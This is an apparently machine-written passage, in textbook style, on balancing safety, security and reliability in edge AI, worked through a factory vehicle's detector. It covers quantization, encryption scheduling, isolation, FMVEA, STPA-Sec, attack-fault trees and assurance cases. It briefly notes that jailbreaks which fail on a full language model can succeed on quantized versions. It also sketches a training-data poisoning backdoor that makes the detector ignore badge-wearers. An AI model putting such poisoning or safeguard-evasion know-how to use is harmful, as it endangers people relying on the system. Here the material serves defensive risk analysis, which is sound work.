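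Quantization can also have uneven effects. In *Jagged Robustness*, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) tested Qwen3-4B, a language model with about four billion parameters. Its safeguards against harmful requests and its performance on bias tests could deteriorate after quantization, while its truthfulness stayed more stable. They also found attacks that failed on the full model but worked on quantized versions.

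Reliability and safety can conflict within one set of fault tests. *The Weight of a Bit* (2026) cites an experiment in which a network with binary weights produced 39% fewer erroneous outputs under faults than a full-precision one, but the share of its errors that were catastrophic was 12% higher. If the 12% is a relative increase, the binary network had about a third fewer catastrophic errors overall (0.61 × 1.12 ≈ 0.68). If it means 12 percentage points, the total could have risen. A team that counted only erroneous outputs would have chosen the binary network without checking whether catastrophic errors had increased.

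#### The price of privacy in training

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn from a model about a single training example, such as a photograph of one worker. The training program adds random noise to the updates of the weights. Formally, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example, and any set of outcomes O, the training method M must satisfy

P[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ.

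A small ε gives strong privacy. At ε = 0.49, including one photograph can make an outcome at most about 1.6 times as likely, apart from the small allowance δ. At ε = 24.66, the limit is about 50 billion times, which guarantees almost no privacy.

Duddu and colleagues measured how much differential privacy reduces accuracy on FashionMNIST. A convolutional network scored 89.9% without it, 86.3% at ε = 24.66, 83.2% at ε = 2.97 and 76.1% at ε = 0.49, so the loss grew as the privacy guarantee got stronger. These figures date from 2019 and come from a small network, so they are a poor guide to how much accuracy current methods would lose. Differential privacy adds nothing to inference time, so the factory vehicle would still produce its results in 45 ms, but the added noise might make some of them wrong, and a timing test would not detect those errors.

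Duddu and colleagues also argue that differential privacy makes networks more fault-tolerant, because it narrows the gap between training and test accuracy. They prove that the gap cannot exceed e^ε − 1 + δ. Once ε is above about 0.69, this limit is more than 100 percentage points, so it does not constrain the gap. They did not inject faults into the private networks, so the benefit is still a conjecture.

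Better engineering may reduce the conflicts inside a model. Researchers have tried training methods that penalise sensitivity to altered inputs and altered weights at the same time, and nobody has shown that a network must become less robust to one to become more robust to the other. A larger network might also be robust to both, but it would need more memory and time on an edge device, so the conflict would then be over resources.

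### Conflicts over time and memory

A faster processor or more memory can usually resolve a conflict over resources, if the manufacturer can afford it and the device can supply the power. Very small devices have the least room for such upgrades. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* cites a survey of machine learning on microcontrollers, which found that strong measures such as masking (hiding a computation's intermediate values) and the encryption protocol TLS needed too much computation. Adversarial training and secure boot, which checks the software when the device starts, were still practical.

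Carmakers have faced the same difficulty for years. Most cars connect their controllers through CAN, a network that has no built-in encryption or authentication. In 2021, Pesé, Schauer and colleagues explained that manufacturers had not adopted secure versions of CAN because these versions used too much of the controllers' computing power, could delay safety-critical messages past their deadlines, and were hard to fit into CAN's short messages.

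#### Encryption that meets its deadlines

In *SEDAN*, Kukkala, Pasricha and Bradley (2020) tried to fit encryption into the spare processing time of a car's controllers. *Robust and Secure Resource Management for Automotive Cyber-Physical Systems* (Kukkala, 2022) describes an example with four controllers and 12 applications. Using 256-bit keys for all encryption overloads two of the controllers, and four applications miss their deadlines.

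SEDAN gives each message a minimum key length that depends on its safety level under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles. A search program then adjusts the key lengths to find the highest total security score while keeping every controller within its capacity and every message on time. Using a shorter key reduces encryption time only a little. On a processor comparable to those in cars, encrypting 16 bytes takes 0.35 ms with a 128-bit key and 0.415 ms with a 256-bit key. The difference adds up when a controller handles many messages.

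Kukkala and colleagues generated test systems from data on a 2016 Chevrolet Camaro and compared SEDAN with an earlier method that used one key length throughout. In the largest system, with 16 controllers, 128-bit keys violated the minimum security requirements 96 times and 192-bit keys did so 31 times. Using 256-bit keys everywhere satisfied the requirements, but some messages missed their deadlines. SEDAN met both the requirements and the deadlines, but with a lower total security score than 256-bit keys would have given.

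The comparison favours SEDAN somewhat, because the earlier method also waits before releasing its keys, which delays messages regardless of key length. The loss of security may matter little in practice, since nobody can guess even a 128-bit key by trying every possibility. SEDAN's use of MD5 to authenticate messages is a more serious weakness, because cryptographers broke that hash function in 2004 and longer encryption keys do not fix it.

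SEDAN works because its designers considered encryption and scheduling together. According to *Cross-Layer Design of Automotive Systems* (2020), finalizing the security mechanisms before arranging the software often leaves no workable system.

#### What isolation costs

An attacker who controls a device's operating system can usually read the model in its memory. Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture prevents this by running the model in a "realm", a virtual machine whose memory the operating system cannot read. *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection* (Abdollahi, Maheri et al., 2025) tested it with eight models, from a 9 MB image classifier to a 1.2 GB chat model. The whole inference service, from loading the model to returning a result, needed 17–22% more instructions in a realm than in an ordinary virtual machine.

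These figures count instructions, not time. No compatible hardware existed, so Abdollahi and colleagues used a simulator from Arm that does not accurately reproduce caches and memory delays. On a real device the extra time could be more or less than 22%, and they do not claim their figures would hold there. Much of the extra work comes from interrupts. Each one makes the processor leave the realm and go through an additional layer of software before the computation can continue.

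The factory vehicle's detector could slow down much more if it normally runs on an accelerator. Secure access to graphics processors and neural accelerators was still a planned addition to Arm's design, so the detector might have to move to the slower general-purpose processor.

In return, isolation gives the model's owner some privacy. Abdollahi and colleagues attacked two image classifiers to find out whether particular images had been in the training data. Isolation lowered the attack's success rate by a reported average of 8.3 percentage points, though the attack did better against the isolated model in 3 of 18 comparisons.

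Isolation can also work against safety. Arm's design does not guarantee a realm processor time by default, and that time is allocated by software the owner distrusts. An attacker who controlled that software could not read the vehicle's model but could stop it from running, so the vehicle would still need its timer.

### Two measures that fit separately but not together

Suppose isolation makes the vehicle's inference take 22% longer. The security team calculates that inference time will rise from 45 ms to 45 × 1.22 = 54.9 ms, which is within the 100 ms limit, and approves it. The reliability team wants to catch soft errors by running the network twice on each image and comparing the results. Without isolation, that takes 2 × 45 = 90 ms, which is also within the limit. With both measures, the vehicle needs 2 × 45 × 1.22 = 109.8 ms and misses its deadline on every image.

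Each team's calculation is correct on its own, but both teams assumed they could use the vehicle's 55 ms of spare time, and nobody has checked whether there is enough for both.

Adding the two overheads underestimates the total time, because the second run also takes place in isolation. Isolation adds 9.9 ms and the second run adds 45 ms, which would bring the total to 99.9 ms, just within the limit. But isolating the second run adds another 9.9 ms, which puts the total over the limit. Engineers have to measure the combination on the board to find such effects.

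The limit comes from safety. ISO 26262 uses the term "fault tolerant time interval" for how long a fault can persist before it creates a hazard. *A Multilayered Security Infrastructure for Connected Vehicles* (2023) notes that this interval can range from a few milliseconds to some seconds, and that the system has to detect and react to the fault within it. For the factory vehicle, the 100 ms covers only the detector's result, and braking takes additional time.

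Driving more slowly could allow more time. At 1.37 m/s instead of 1.5 m/s, the vehicle would travel 15 cm in 109.8 ms, the same distance as before. The factory could then have both protections, but its vehicles would be about 9% slower. A second processor that ran the duplicate at the same time would bring inference back to about 55 ms, but it would cost money and use energy.

The second run catches an error that occurs during one computation and not the other. If a bit has flipped in the stored weights, both runs use the wrong weight and produce the same wrong answer. When the two answers differ, the mismatch doesn't show which is right, so the vehicle has to brake or run the network a third time. Three runs take 135 ms even without isolation.

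Protection that takes less computation may therefore be enough. Shafique, Marchisio and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Energy-Efficient and Secure Edge AI*, describe methods that need no second run. They limit the values inside a network to a normal range, so that a corrupted number cannot become enormous. In one experiment they cite, limiting values this way improved an image classifier's accuracy under faults by 68.92% on average. It would not catch errors that stay within the normal range.

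Another possibility is to repeat only the layers where errors do most damage. *SPINE* (Guimarães, Kersz and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for finding them, which flips bits in a quantized network's weights on the edge processor that will run it and records how sensitive each layer is. If the sensitive layers of the vehicle's network take up 40% of its running time, repeating them in isolation gives a running time of 45 × 1.4 × 1.22 = 76.9 ms.

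### How to choose

To choose a design, the vehicle's engineers can first discard any that is dominated, meaning that another is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. The remaining designs form the Pareto front, where improving one attribute always means giving up some of another. The table uses the assumed 22% overhead and adds an invented design that repeats the sensitive layers on a slower processor.

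| Design | Time | Model isolated? | Computation repeated | On the Pareto front? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra protection | 45 ms | No | 0% | Yes |
| Isolation | 54.9 ms | Yes | 0% | Yes |
| Isolation, sensitive layers repeated | 76.9 ms | Yes | 40% | Yes |
| Sensitive layers repeated on a slower processor | 85 ms | No | 40% | No |
| Full second run | 90 ms | No | 100% | Yes |
| Isolation and full second run | 109.8 ms | Yes | 100% | Yes |

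The front excludes only one design and still includes the one that misses the deadline. Engineers need thresholds to choose among the rest. If they require results within 100 ms, an isolated model and sensitive layers that run twice, only the 76.9 ms design remains. SEDAN likewise treats deadlines and minimum key lengths as fixed requirements, and maximises security only within them.

Adding up weighted scores is a common alternative, but it is risky for safety. The design that takes 109.8 ms could rank first if it earned enough points for isolation and repetition, even though the vehicle would react too late.

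With isolation, repeating another 10% of the computation adds about 5.5 ms, so the vehicle could repeat up to 82% within the deadline. Doing so would leave no margin if a background program or a hot chip slowed the computation. At half clock speed, even the 76.9 ms design would take about 154 ms, and the timer would have to stop the vehicle.

For more complicated designs, a program can search for the Pareto front. Shafique and colleagues describe one that looks for neural networks with a good combination of accuracy, latency, energy and memory on a given accelerator. Compared with a network hand-designed by experts, the network it found had 79% lower latency and used 88% less energy and 63% less memory, with only a 1% loss of accuracy. Such a search compares networks only on the attributes its designers specify, so if they leave out security, it could select a network that has excellent latency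 and energy use but is easy to attack.

The front is also only as reliable as the measurements behind it. In the table of results on handwritten digits, the network with 40% of its weights pruned seems to dominate the unpruned one at 40% faults because it is smaller and much more accurate, but with five runs the accuracy difference could be luck. For a safety threshold, engineers should measure how often accuracy falls below an acceptable level rather than average accuracy. This takes enough runs to observe the rare collapses.

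## How can accidents and attacks be analysed together?

Before engineers can measure how often the factory vehicle fails to stop for a person, they need to know how that could happen, by accident or through an attack. Safety engineers have traced accidents to their causes for decades, and researchers have extended several of their methods to attacks. Depending on the method, engineers go through the vehicle part by part, examine the commands that control it, or work backwards from the accident.

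### Failure tables with vulnerabilities

The US Department of Defense developed failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) in the 1950s to make military equipment more reliable. Engineers divide a system into parts and list how each part can fail, the causes and effects of each failure and, where possible, how often it occurs. In *Security Application of Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, Schmittner, Gruber and colleagues (2014) added vulnerabilities and attackers to the analysis and called the result failure mode, vulnerabilities and effects analysis (FMVEA).

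For the attacks, analysts take each part and go through STRIDE, a checklist of six threats: spoofing an identity, tampering with data, repudiating an action, disclosing information, denying service and gaining privileges. They then look for a vulnerability that would let somebody carry out the threat. Part of the vehicle's table might look like this:

| Part | What goes wrong | Cause or vulnerability | Effect on the vehicle | Severity |
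|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | Misses a person | Compression made it poor at recognising people who crouch | The backup stops the vehicle | Marginal |
| Detector | An intruder swaps the model (tampering) | The vehicle does not check who signed the file | The backup stops the vehicle | Marginal |
| Backup stop | Does not react | Dirt on the sensor | None while the detector works | Insignificant |
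| Internal network | An intruder floods it (denial of service) | Any device can send unlimited messages | The timer stops the vehicle | Marginal |

No row in the table ends with an injury, because each row covers one problem while the rest of the vehicle works. The vehicle hits somebody when the detector misses a person and the backup has a dirty sensor, but the table has no row for that combination. An analyst could rate every row as if the backup did not exist, but then the ratings would not reflect the backup's benefit.

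Schmittner and colleagues acknowledge that FMVEA analyses only single causes and could overlook attacks with several stages. In their worked example of an engine test stand, an attacker can pose as a measuring device and intercept login details. They rate this as "insignificant" because it causes no immediate danger, although they note that the attacker could use the login for further attacks. An analyst who did not follow the connection from the Jeep's radio to its brakes might have given the radio a similar rating.

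FMVEA also scores how likely an attack is. Analysts give one to three points each for the attacker's motivation, the attacker's capabilities, how easy the system is to reach and how common its components are. A skilled hacker with no special interest in the factory might score 1 + 2 for motivation and capabilities. The vehicle might add 2 + 2 for its private network and commercially available parts, making a total of 7 out of 12. A determined insider with few technical skills would score 3 + 1 + 2 + 2 = 8. These scores help rank attacks, but analysts cannot convert a 7 into attacks per year or compare it with a detector's miss rate. Schmittner and colleagues recommend FMVEA for qualitative analysis early in the design.

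### Unsafe commands

The *STPA Handbook* contrasts Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which does not start from broken parts, with the traditional approach of examining each component separately and then combining the results. The traditional approach can miss accidents like the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, whose legs and software both met their requirements.

The analysts first decide which losses they want to prevent and which hazards could lead to them. They then draw the system as a set of controllers that send commands and receive feedback. On the factory vehicle, the motion controller sends the brake command, and the detector's output is part of the controller's feedback. For each command, the analysts ask when it would be dangerous to omit it, give it, give it at the wrong time, or end it too soon or too late. Finally, they look for scenarios that could lead to each unsafe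 command.

Young and Leveson, in *Systems thinking for safety and security*, extended this approach to attacks, and the extension became known as STPA-Sec. In practice, the analysts add scenarios in which somebody causes the unsafe command on purpose:

| Problem with the brake command | How it could happen by accident | How an attacker could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| The controller does not brake for a person | The detector misses a crouching mechanic | A doctored model reports "no person" |
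| It brakes hard when the aisle is clear, and a tall load falls on a bystander | The detector mistakes a hanging coat for a person | Somebody holds up a life-size photograph |
| It brakes too late | A hot chip and a log upload slow the detector | Flooding delays the detector's result |
| It releases the brakes while the mechanic is still in front | The detector loses sight of the mechanic | An intruder sends a false "path clear" message |

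The falling load and the early release are easy to overlook in a table of component failures because the brakes work in both. The analysis produces design constraints. For example, the vehicle must not move off until the detector and the backup have both reported a clear path for a full second. Each constraint can later become a claim in an assurance case.

STPA does not produce probabilities, so it cannot show whether the late braking deserves more money than the early release. It also depends heavily on the people who do it. In *STPA-SafeSec*, Friedberg, McLaughlin and colleagues (2017) presented a later version designed for systems such as power grids. Kolb and colleagues found that this version was still a manual process that needed experts in the field, and the published examples in their survey had only six and ten components. An analysis that concentrates on braking may also overlook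 an intruder who copies images of workers without interfering with the vehicle's movement.

### Trees of faults and attacks

A fault tree starts with an accident at the top and branches down into its causes. Under an AND gate, all the causes must occur for the event above to happen, while under an OR gate one is enough. An attack tree breaks down an attacker's goal in the same way. Kumar and Stoelinga (2017) combined the two in *Quantitative Security and Safety Analysis with Attack-Fault Trees* to calculate the likelihood, cost and impact of a disruption.

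For the factory vehicle, the event at the top is that it does not stop for a person. This happens if the detector misses the person and the backup stop also fails. Suppose that each has a probability of 0.001 per demand, where a demand is an occasion when somebody is in the vehicle's path. If the two are independent, the probability that both fail is

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001,

or one in a million.

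Now suppose that the operator uses the same wireless link to update the detector's model and the backup's settings. An intruder who takes over the link can disable both. If the probability of this is 0.0001 per demand, the tree needs an OR gate at the top, with the compromised link on one side and the double failure on the other. The total is

0.0001 + (1 − 0.0001) × 0.000001 ≈ 0.000101,

about 100 times as high as before. The link now accounts for 99% of the risk. If the engineers halve the detector's miss rate, the total falls by about 0.5%, whereas halving the chance of a compromise reduces it by almost 50%.

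The result depends on where the analysts put the compromise in the tree. Suppose one team adds it to the causes of a detector failure and another adds it to the causes of a backup failure, as two separate events. Each component's failure probability rises to about 0.0011, and the tree gives 0.0011 × 0.0011 ≈ 0.0000012. That is about 80 times too low, because the calculation assumes that the intruder would have to succeed twice, independently.

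Attack-fault trees represent shared causes with a gate called a functional dependency. When the gate's trigger occurs, every event that depends on the trigger occurs too. In *Parametric analyses of attack-fault trees*, André, Lime and colleagues (2019) give the example of a power supply whose failure turns off both the alarm and the security cameras. The gate only helps if somebody has noticed the dependency. If the people drawing the tree did not know that the backup gets its settings over the wireless link, the tree would still give a figure of one in a million.

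### Why the attack probability is hardest to justify

Engineers can estimate the first two inputs by running repeated trials of the detector and the backup. If the detector finds the person in all 3,000 realistic trials, for example, they can be 95% confident that its miss rate is below 0.001 in similar conditions. They cannot test the compromised link this way, because hired testers cannot show how often somebody else will attack it.

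Past attacks are not much help either, because attackers keep changing their targets and strategies, as Stoelinga, Kolb and colleagues argue in *The marriage between safety and cybersecurity*. A detector's miss rate can also change, but the mechanics in the aisle are not trying to increase it.

A probability per demand is also an odd way to express a compromise, because an intruder who takes over the link may keep control for days. Suppose forty vehicles together face 2,000 demands a day. A probability of 0.0001 could mean that a separate attack succeeds about once every five days. It could also mean that an intruder controls the whole fleet for one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years, and that the vehicles fail at every demand that day until somebody shuts them down. The average is the same, but the second pattern could injure many people before anyone understood the cause, and no factory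 has records long enough to estimate how often it happens.

Fault trees and attack trees combine probabilities differently. Suppose there are two ways to break into the vehicle, with success probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2. A fault tree treats them as independent events and gives a 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.44 chance that at least one succeeds. An attack tree usually assumes that the attacker picks the better option, which gives 0.3. Stoelinga and colleagues warn that existing analysis methods do not account for this difference.

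Steiner and Liggesmeyer assign probabilities to faults but rate attacks only as low, medium or high. This better reflects how little anyone knows about the likelihood of attacks, but it rules out a single total such as 0.000101.

*Quantitative analysis of attack-fault trees via Markov decision processes* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2024) gives attacks a cost instead, and calculates the best chance of success an attacker can get for each budget. In a small example, an attacker wins by disabling either of a system's two components. A component is disabled only if it fails at random, which has probability 0.5, and the attacker also attacks it, which costs 10. An attacker who has to act before seeing any failures can pay 10 for a 50% chance of success or 20 for a 75% chance. An attacker who can see which component has failed gets the 75% chance for at most 10. At the factory, an attacker who notices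 that the backup sensor is broken only has to defeat the detector. Costs such as equipment and working hours may be easier to estimate than probabilities, but they do not show whether anyone wants to spend the money.

Engineers can also leave the uncertain number open and calculate the largest acceptable value. If the factory can accept a failure probability of 0.00001 per demand, the compromised link may contribute at most about 0.000009. A tool by André and colleagues similarly treats the time and cost of attacks as unknowns and calculates the values for which an attack would succeed. Engineers must still justify that the real value is on the safe side of the limit, but they no longer need an exact figure.

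### SAFT-GT builds trees from running software

Drawing an attack-fault tree by hand takes a long time, and a software update can make it out of date. The trees in the survey by Kolb and colleagues had at most 24 gates. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (Pekaric, Groner and colleagues, 2026) describes SAFT-GT, a set of tools that generates much of the tree automatically and can do so again when the system changes.

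The test system was a small drone that receives its flight path from a control computer over Wi-Fi. A safety expert first draws a fault tree by hand. It shows that the drone might hit a person because a rotor is damaged or because messages get lost. The expert marks the events that an attacker could also cause and states what kind of attack it would take. For lost messages, this is an attack that makes part of the system unavailable.

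SAFT-GT then examines the running software and records which programs exchange messages and which libraries they use. It looks up these libraries in public databases of known vulnerabilities and builds a small attack tree for each vulnerable component. It connects these trees to the fault tree using fragments that the researchers wrote by hand in advance. In one such fragment, an attacker can corrupt a computer by corrupting any program on it. On the drone, SAFT-GT found that the program supplying the flight path used a messaging library with a known flaw that lets an attacker flood a device with traffic. It attached this flaw to the branch for lost messages.

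A separate program, the model checker Storm, calculates the average time until the accident at the top of the tree. For the attacks, SAFT-GT uses the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the probability p that somebody will exploit a vulnerability. It converts p into a rate with the formula

λ = −ln(1 − p) / 30 days.

A score of 10% gives an average of 285 days until a successful attack. However, EPSS covers exploitation anywhere in the world and does not measure whether anybody wants to attack this particular drone. Pekaric and colleagues also say at one point that the score covers the first 12 months after disclosure. Using 12 months in the formula instead of 30 days would raise the average to nine and a half years.

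Random faults need as much care as attacks. In the published example, a damaged rotor has a probability of 0.7, but the file for Storm uses the same number as a rate. If time is measured in seconds, as it is for the attacks, the rotor would last 1.4 seconds on average and no attack could visibly change the result. The figures are only illustrative, but they show how easy it is to mix incompatible numbers in a tree.

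Pekaric and colleagues advise users to ignore the absolute result and watch how it changes. A shorter time means that the accident has become more likely, for example because someone has published a new vulnerability. (The paper states the reverse in one place, apparently by mistake.)

The drone's software had 21 programs and 265 dependencies, and SAFT-GT found 77 known vulnerabilities relevant to the accidents in the fault trees. The largest tree had 1,845 nodes and 814 gates. A full run took about 15 minutes, most of it spent searching the databases and listing the dependencies. Storm took less than four seconds per tree. This is fast enough to reassess a vehicle after an update, but too slow for decisions made while it is moving, such as whether to brake. Some of the vulnerabilities came from a text search that tends to produce false matches, so the tree may be larger than it should be.

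The researchers also presented SAFT-GT to seven experts at a two-hour workshop. Six rated the overall approach relevant or very relevant, but only one rated it applicable, and the other six were neutral. The experts all came from research, knew more about safety than security, and did not use the tools themselves. The evaluation shows that SAFT-GT can build large trees quickly, but the researchers did not test whether the trees contain the attacks that matter. They could have asked security testers to attack the drone, for instance, and compared their routes with the branches.

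The main gap for edge AI is that SAFT-GT looks for known flaws in software packages. It could find a flaw in the library that runs the vehicle's detector, but it would miss a doctored model file, which has no entry in a vulnerability database. One of the experts raised a similar problem with attacks that flip bits in memory. Covering these would require extending the approach. Users can add such attacks by hand if they think of them.

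### What changes when a part is learned

A valve can stick open, stick shut or leak, and an engineer can write a row for each. An engineer can also write rows for a detector that misses a person, reports one who is not there, puts a person in the wrong place or answers too late, but nobody can list all the causes. The detector might miss people who crouch, people in low sun, people behind a trolley, or only people who crouch behind a trolley in low sun. Most such combinations need no hardware fault, as Zhao points out about perception systems in general.

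STPA handles this better because it treats the detector's output as feedback that may be wrong for any reason. Engineers can use it to derive the rule that the controller must never rely on the detector alone. They still have to test the detector to find which images fool it, because STPA cannot identify them.

Some threats never touch the vehicle. For example, an attacker might add training images that show people wearing a certain badge but are labelled as empty aisles. The detector could then learn to ignore anyone wearing the badge and still do well in ordinary tests. An analysis limited to the vehicle will miss this attack, whichever method the engineers use. To include it, they can add the training data as a part in the FMVEA table, the data supplier as a controller in STPA, or the poisoning as a branch of the tree. SAFT-GT examines only running software, so it would not add the training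 data automatically.

In the tree, a person with the badge has only the backup for protection, so the probability that the vehicle does not stop rises from one in a million to one in a thousand. If the badge appears in one demand in 10,000, the average probability over all demands rises by only about 10%. An engineer who looked at the average could easily dismiss the attack.

Averages can also hide a shared weakness when there is no attacker. Fault trees normally assume that the events at the bottom are independent, but a detector's errors depend on what is in front of it. Suppose that the backup uses a laser scanner and that steam from a cleaning machine fills the aisle in 1% of demands. In steam, the detector and the scanner each fail 5% of the time, and in clear air each fails 0.05% of the time. Both still have an average failure probability of about 0.001, exactly as in the original tree.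 The probability that both fail is now

0.01 × 0.05² + 0.99 × 0.0005² ≈ 0.000025,

about 25 times the original one in a million.

The engineers would have to test the detector and the scanner together on the same scenes, because separate tests would not reveal this even if both averages were accurate. They could expect about 25 double failures in 10,000 trials in steam, but would probably see none in as many trials in clear air.

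## Should the concerns share one assurance case?

Suppose the factory bans steam cleaning while the vehicles are running, and the detector and scanner then perform well together in clear-air trials. The safety argument still needs evidence that no intruder has changed the model or the scanner settings since the trials. The engineers could include that evidence in the same assurance case, take it from a security case that another team maintains, or trust the security specialists to deal with it.

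### Three positions

Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud (2013), in *Security-Informed Safety*, argue for a combined case, with the slogan "if it's not secure, it's not safe". They started with an outline safety case for a small device such as a medical infusion pump. The case's top claim is that the device delivers its service properly, now and in the future, supported by claims about configuration, training, the supply chain and the design. They then asked what an attacker would change in the outline.

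The outline grew from 16 claims to 22. The new claims include that the device does not help anyone attack it or other systems, that confidential information stays confidential, and that somebody detects and responds to malicious events. Other claims kept their wording but became harder to support. For example, it is harder to show that the supplier delivers a device equivalent to the one evaluators examined if someone may have tampered with it on the way. The evidence is also open to doubt, because an attacker could alter a testing tool to hide faults.

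The idea of merging the fields of safety and security dates back at least to Pfitzmann's *Why Safety and Security should and will merge* (2004), which predicted that more and more computer systems would be critical for both.

Johnson and Kelly (2019), in *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security*, prefer coordinating safety and security work to using a unified method. They point out that industry has not widely adopted any unified method, and they blame methods that ignore how differently the two professions think and work. In their framework, each team keeps its own process and expertise, and the teams exchange information at agreed synchronisation points. Their documents are linked, so a change to the entry for a vulnerability leads to an update of the related hazards. The teams still produce an integrated argument at the end, so Johnson and Kelly disagree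 with Bloomfield and colleagues more about how people should work than about the final document.

Fully separate assurance is attractive because specialists vouch only for what they understand, but its supporters are harder to find in print. In *Safety and Cybersecurity*, a mailing-list discussion among safety engineers, Thomas (2016) attributes to a participant named Laible a version of the view in which safety experts should rely on cybersecurity experts to assure them that attacks cannot affect safety. Thomas disagrees with this view, so Laible's own version may be more careful. In *The Intertwining of Safety and Security*, an earlier discussion on the same list, Ladkin (2016) mentions meeting many people who think that engineers can handle safety and security separately in industrial control systems.

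### The argument for combining, step by step

The case for combination has four steps:

1. Safety, security and reliability affect one another.
2. Teams that write separate cases take the other concerns for granted.
3. Each case can therefore be valid although the system is unacceptable.
4. The teams should therefore write one case.

The Jeep's radio and the delays caused by encryption are good evidence that the concerns affect one another. There is less agreement on whether safety engineers need a separate security analysis to deal with this. Driscoll (2016), replying to Ladkin in *The Intertwining of Safety and Security*, argued that when the permitted failure probability is around 10⁻⁷ or lower, nature can produce anything a human attacker can. A system designed correctly for safety would then already cover the attacks that matter to safety. Driscoll made an exception for coordinated attacks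 on independent components, and Chris Johnson (2016) added in the same discussion that attackers can plan and repeat their attempts until they find a weakness.

Driscoll's argument offers little reassurance at the factory. According to *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, learned models for common classification tasks get between one in ten and one in a thousand cases wrong. The vehicle can do much better only because it also has an independent backup, and an intruder who controls the wireless link can disable both the model and the backup at once, a kind of attack Driscoll excluded.

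A blog from Imperial College London notes that some people reject the slogan for a different reason: a component can be insecure without making the system unsafe, because designers can limit what it can do. For example, if the backup reliably stops the vehicle whatever the detector reports, tampering with the detector is a nuisance rather than a danger. But the engineers then need to show that an intruder cannot reach the backup, so they still need a security argument, though about a simpler part.

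Protecting the safety functions may not be enough either. Ladkin argues that even perfect, uncompromised safety functions can leave an unacceptable risk from intruders. For example, an intruder might take over the factory's route planner and park the vehicles across a fire exit. The vehicles would still stop correctly for people, but they would block the way out. This matters for a proposal that Much (2016) quotes in the discussion with Thomas. Guidance from DKE, a German standards body, reportedly requires engineers to treat security measures for safety functions differently from those for ordinary operation. The route planner would probably count as ordinary operation.

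The second step is true of careless separate cases but not of all separate cases. A safety team can write down that it assumes nobody has changed the model, and ask the security team to prove it. The third step depends on whether anybody does. If A stands for "nobody has changed the model" and S for "the vehicle is safe", the safety team may have shown only that

A → S,

that is, if A is true, then so is S. The team's reasoning remains valid if A is false, but then it no longer supports S. A combined case makes A a claim that needs its own evidence. Teams can also make assumptions that are reasonable separately but not together, as when two teams each planned to use the vehicle's 55 ms of spare time.

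The fourth step does not follow from the other three. They show that somebody must check what each team assumes about the others' work, which the teams can do in one combined case or in separate cases coordinated by an agreement. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) also leave the form open in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, where they see a potential benefit in a case, "or set of linked cases", that includes the effects of security on safety.

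### Objections to a combined case

Assurance cases are already large. AMLAS, a method for safety cases about learned components, requires 34 pieces of evidence for a single component, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies it to a pedestrian emergency braking system. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) describes safety cases for autonomous systems as expensive to create and difficult to maintain. A combined case would be even larger. Authors can divide it into modules so that a braking specialist doesn't have to read about encryption keys, but somebody still has to read across the modules, because the boundaries between them can hide interactions just as the boundaries between separate cases do.

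Few people are qualified in both safety and security. Johnson and Kelly describe security teams as small and short of skilled staff, so their members may be unable to attend every meeting that a joint analysis requires. They also warn that specialists in one field may be overconfident about the other. Authors of a combined case don't all need to know both fields, since each can write the part they understand. The trade-offs are harder, because a safety engineer and a security engineer have to work on them together. Coordinated cases also need both engineers for the trade-offs, but take up less of their time on everything else.

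Secrecy is a more serious obstacle. Certifiers expect an open safety argument, but Johnson and Kelly warn that it can reveal the system's weaknesses to attackers. For instance, a report on attempts to break into the vehicle's update link might describe a flaw that half the fleet still has. The teams can put the claim in the shared case and restrict access to the report, and Johnson and Kelly's framework includes steps for limiting what the teams share. The safety reviewers must then accept a claim without seeing the evidence, so they need an independent assessor who has seen it. This arrangement works equally well in either form.

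Security arguments also expire sooner. Johnson, Gheraibia and Kelly (2020) explain in *Independent Co-Assurance using the Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF)* that a safety case normally stays valid until somebody makes a major change to the system or its use, while a newly discovered vulnerability can undermine a security argument overnight. Bloomfield and colleagues expect protection to weaken as attackers improve, which may shorten equipment's useful life. If the factory's safety case should last five years and a review of the update link stays valid for six months, the link will need ten reviews in that time.

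Keeping the faster-changing security argument out of the safety case would not stop the safety case from depending on the update link. If the two cases were separate and exchanged no information, the security review could lapse while the safety case still appeared valid. It is better to give the security claims expiry dates and reopen only the safety claims that rely on them.

Strong evidence about one concern could also distract reviewers from weak evidence about another. A reviewer who has read thirty good reports on braking and detection may be lenient about one thin report on the wireless link. Johnson, Gheraibia and Kelly regard safety and security risks as incommensurable, meaning we cannot judge them by the same standards. Safety engineers are conservative about any risk of injury, while security engineers often weigh a risk against the benefits of accepting it. The same feature may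 count for one concern and against the other. For example, spare components help a system survive failures but give an attacker more options.

With separate cases, a security specialist can reject the security case however good the braking tests are. A combined case can keep this veto by requiring a separate signature for each concern, but it also must not merge the concerns into an overall score.

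There is little evidence from practice about which form works better. Bloomfield and colleagues present an outline for an imaginary device. Johnson, Gheraibia and Kelly demonstrate their framework by linking 27 software requirements from IEC 61508, a general functional safety standard, with 21 from Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. Neither exercise shows that a real project found more problems or had fewer accidents. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* that organisations adopt even ordinary safety cases because they seem sensible, without conclusive evidence that they work.

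The choice therefore depends on who builds the system. A manufacturer that designs the whole vehicle and employs both kinds of specialist can reasonably write a combined case. If a manufacturer buys the detector from one supplier and the update service from another, coordinated cases are more practical, because each supplier can defend its own claims and keep its secrets.

### The factory vehicle's case in both forms

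Authors often draw assurance cases in Goal Structuring Notation. A goal (G) is a claim, a strategy (S) explains how the authors divide a goal into smaller ones, and evidence (E) supports the goals at the bottom. In outline, a combined case for the vehicle might look like this, with invented figures:

- Context: the vehicle moves at 1.5 m/s in one hall, on one type of board, with one version of the model. Nobody uses steam while vehicles are running. An attacker may be within radio range or have ten minutes alone with a vehicle.
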